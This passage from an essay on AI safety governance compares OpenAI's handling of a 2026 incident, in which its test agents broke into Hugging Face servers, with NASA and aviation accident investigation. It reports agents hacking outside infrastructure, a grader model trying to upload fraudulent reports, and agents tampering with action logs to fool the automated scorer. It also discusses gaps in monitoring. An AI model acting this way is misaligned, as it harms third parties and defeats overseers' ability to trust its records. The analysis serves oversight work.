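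So the lesson about information applies to AI developers with little change. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

AI developers also have an advantage over NASA. Shuttle losses were too rare for NASA to learn much by counting them, but agents misbehave often enough for a developer to compare cases, many of which do little damage. Agents also leave written records. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This advantage may be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's tests, the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, revealed much less about potential misbehavior.

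OpenAI's list still falls well short of aviation's accident records. The company decides what goes on it, and the total of 19 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. Better monitoring could also raise the total even as the agents' behavior improves. In September, Fortune covered an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, involving a German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI regarded it as another instance of a problem it had already described, and said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases. Developers could decide in advance which events they must report, a remedy that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also describes.

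Secondhand records are even less reliable. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, states that no agents left OpenAI's network. That may be true of the model files, but it is misleading because the agents were running commands on another company's servers.

The delay between an incident and its discovery is probably a better measure of a developer's checks, for now, than the number of incidents. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and more than two months to discover the wallet payment. If such delays shrink to hours, OpenAI's checks are probably improving, even if the list of known incidents gets longer.

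### Young companies and automated checkers

Barkett and colleagues note that none of the leading AI laboratories is much more than a decade old. Fast-growing companies merge teams and replace managers for ordinary reasons, so these changes are weaker warning signs than they would be at an old refinery.

Resignations are also hard to interpret. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that competition for AI experts lets them choose their employers, and that some move because of how seriously a company seems to take safety. An engineer who lost faith in NASA's management of the Shuttle had no competing Shuttle program to join. An AI researcher can leave over a smaller disagreement, so one resignation reveals less about the company. Resignations are more informative when several people leave separately and give the same specific reason.

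Barkett and colleagues suggest looking instead at how companies revise their safety frameworks. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if its standards are slipping. This test will be hard to apply because developers release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's release. They also propose checking whether each revision makes the rules stricter or looser, which is easier.

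Headcount is also a weaker measure of safety work at AI developers, because software now does part of the checking. In January 2026, OpenAI described using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehavior. Conversations in which the user's mood had worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. No safety office could read all those conversations by hand, so a small team with good software may check more than a large team without it.

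But automated checkers have faults too. In the hospital data case, the model that graded the agent's work marked some of its responses correct and did not consistently flag the behavior. In October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

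Software also checks only what people connect it to. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

At NASA, it was useful to compare the number of safety staff with the number of flights. At an AI developer, it is more useful to know what share of training and testing the monitors cover, and how many alerts each person has to judge. It also matters who can switch a monitor off. If the researchers who want a result can do that, the monitor lacks independence, like an inspector who reports to the factory manager.

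### Who investigates, and with what powers

The NTSB can investigate an air accident without the manufacturer's consent and can subpoena records and testimony. No equivalent body examines accidents at AI developers. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI asked them to, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

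They produced a 91-page analysis, and METR thanked OpenAI for the data and for arranging conversations with staff. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the late-May warning, the response to the server failure and the discovery of the break-in. Those periods would show the most about how the company handled the danger, and the account of them comes from OpenAI.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents at AI developers the first test of these powers. In early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic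 and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that its research exemption excludes such tests.

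Under a voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for, the US government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government can evidently stop a release, but the framework does not create a body that explains accidents to the public.

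| | Who starts the inquiry | Access to evidence | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The NTSB | Can compel records and testimony | Recommendations |
| METR and Redwood Research, 2026 | OpenAI | What OpenAI provided | None |
| European Commission | The Commission | Can request information and evaluate models | Fines and limits on sales |
| U.S. voluntary framework | No accident inquiries | Early access to models | None under the framework |

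The Commission is only a partial substitute for an accident investigator, because it has to establish whether a company broke the law, while an investigator tries to explain what happened. A company that could be fined has reason to say less. One of the lessons for AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is that blame is the enemy of safety, and air accident investigators keep blame out of their inquiries for a similar reason. Still, a regulator needs the power to demand information, because a developer might stop volunteering it.

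When outside investigation is weak, a company's own safety function and record-keeping matter more, because nobody else may reconstruct what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep specified information and give it to investigators on request. Kroll and colleagues point out that software can be traced more completely than many physical products, but that developers often record the reasons for their decisions haphazardly. For example, a developer may recover everything an agent wrote but still not know why a manager restarted a test.

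### Harm to strangers, and competitors

An AI developer may not know at once that it has had an accident, as NASA did when a Shuttle broke up. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

Boeing's airplanes also killed people who had no connection with the company, but nobody could overlook the crashes. Someone whose data an AI agent copies may never notice, or may not know whom to tell. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of safety, which strengthens the case for checks that don't depend on the victims. Outsiders also need a way to report suspicious activity, and how quickly a developer notifies the people its agents affect is worth tracking. OpenAI was still notifying some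 affected people in September, according to SiliconANGLE.

Competition is the difference that most limits what carries over to AI developers. NASA worried about its schedule, but it had no competitor about to launch a shuttle. Boeing's position was more like an AI developer's, since it chose to modify the 737 after Airbus announced the A320neo. Barkett and colleagues think the pressure on AI developers has few precedents outside wartime, because rivalry between the United States and China adds to rivalry between companies.

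A safety office that delays a dangerous model protects the public less if another company releases a similar one a month later. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking ability before long. Against the use of models for hacking, rules that bind all developers therefore matter more than a strong safety office at one company.

The lesson still applies to accidents inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a better check at OpenAI could have prevented the break-in whatever its competitors were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training runs in 2026, so competition doesn't make delay impossible.

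NASA and the aviation industry could investigate their disasters and repair their organizations afterward. Barkett and colleagues raise the possibility that a large enough AI failure would leave no chance to recover, or would be too hard to understand. Nobody knows how likely that is. If it is a serious possibility, checks before an accident matter more for AI developers than they did in the older industries, and waiting for an inquiry to show what to fix is a worse plan.

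### Is AI really an exception?

Researchers in system safety think most of these differences make AI less of an exception than many people believe. Their discipline treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. They argue that the people who check any technology, including AI, need independence, resources and influence.

Like Perrow, Kroll and colleagues stress unexpected interactions between parts that each work as intended. A model can therefore pass its tests and still be part of a dangerous system. Someone has to examine the whole system, and that person needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without these, they warn, a critic may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent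 was an exercise.

Their best example comes from software companies. Engineers who keep a large online service running agree with managers on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If the service has to work 99.9 percent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the company's culture discourages this, and a written review is expected afterward.

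This shows that fast-moving software companies can accept a check on their own releases. But downtime is easy to measure, happens often and costs the company money. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is much harder to measure, and most of the harm from an attack may fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure, such as regulation, may be necessary where a company's interests conflict with safety.

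The Hugging Face incident supports part of their reply. OpenAI had effective safeguards, and the failure lay in running these tests without them. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. It also mattered that the late-May warning did not reach the people who needed it.

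There is less evidence on independence. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone who asked to stop the tests and was overruled. An independent office would have had no reason to step in if it never heard about the message board. OpenAI has since put much more computing power into monitoring, which may mean that cost had limited it before, but the company does not say so.

The reply is also hard to disprove, like other organizational explanations of accidents. Barkett and colleagues concede that their own argument has a similar problem, because the departures of safety researchers and the changes to safety policies fit both a company whose standards are slipping and one that is learning under difficult conditions.

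The system safety researchers' reply is weakest where the agents interfered with the checks. According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, then spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimately obtained to the automated scorer, including by tampering with the logs of their actions. Before the older disasters, people left records blank or filled them in wrongly, but the hardware never changed them. A false log could still mislead a safety office that had its own budget and a say in every decision. At an AI developer, the office would also need records that the agents cannot alter, and staff who know enough about the agents to test whether they can alter them.
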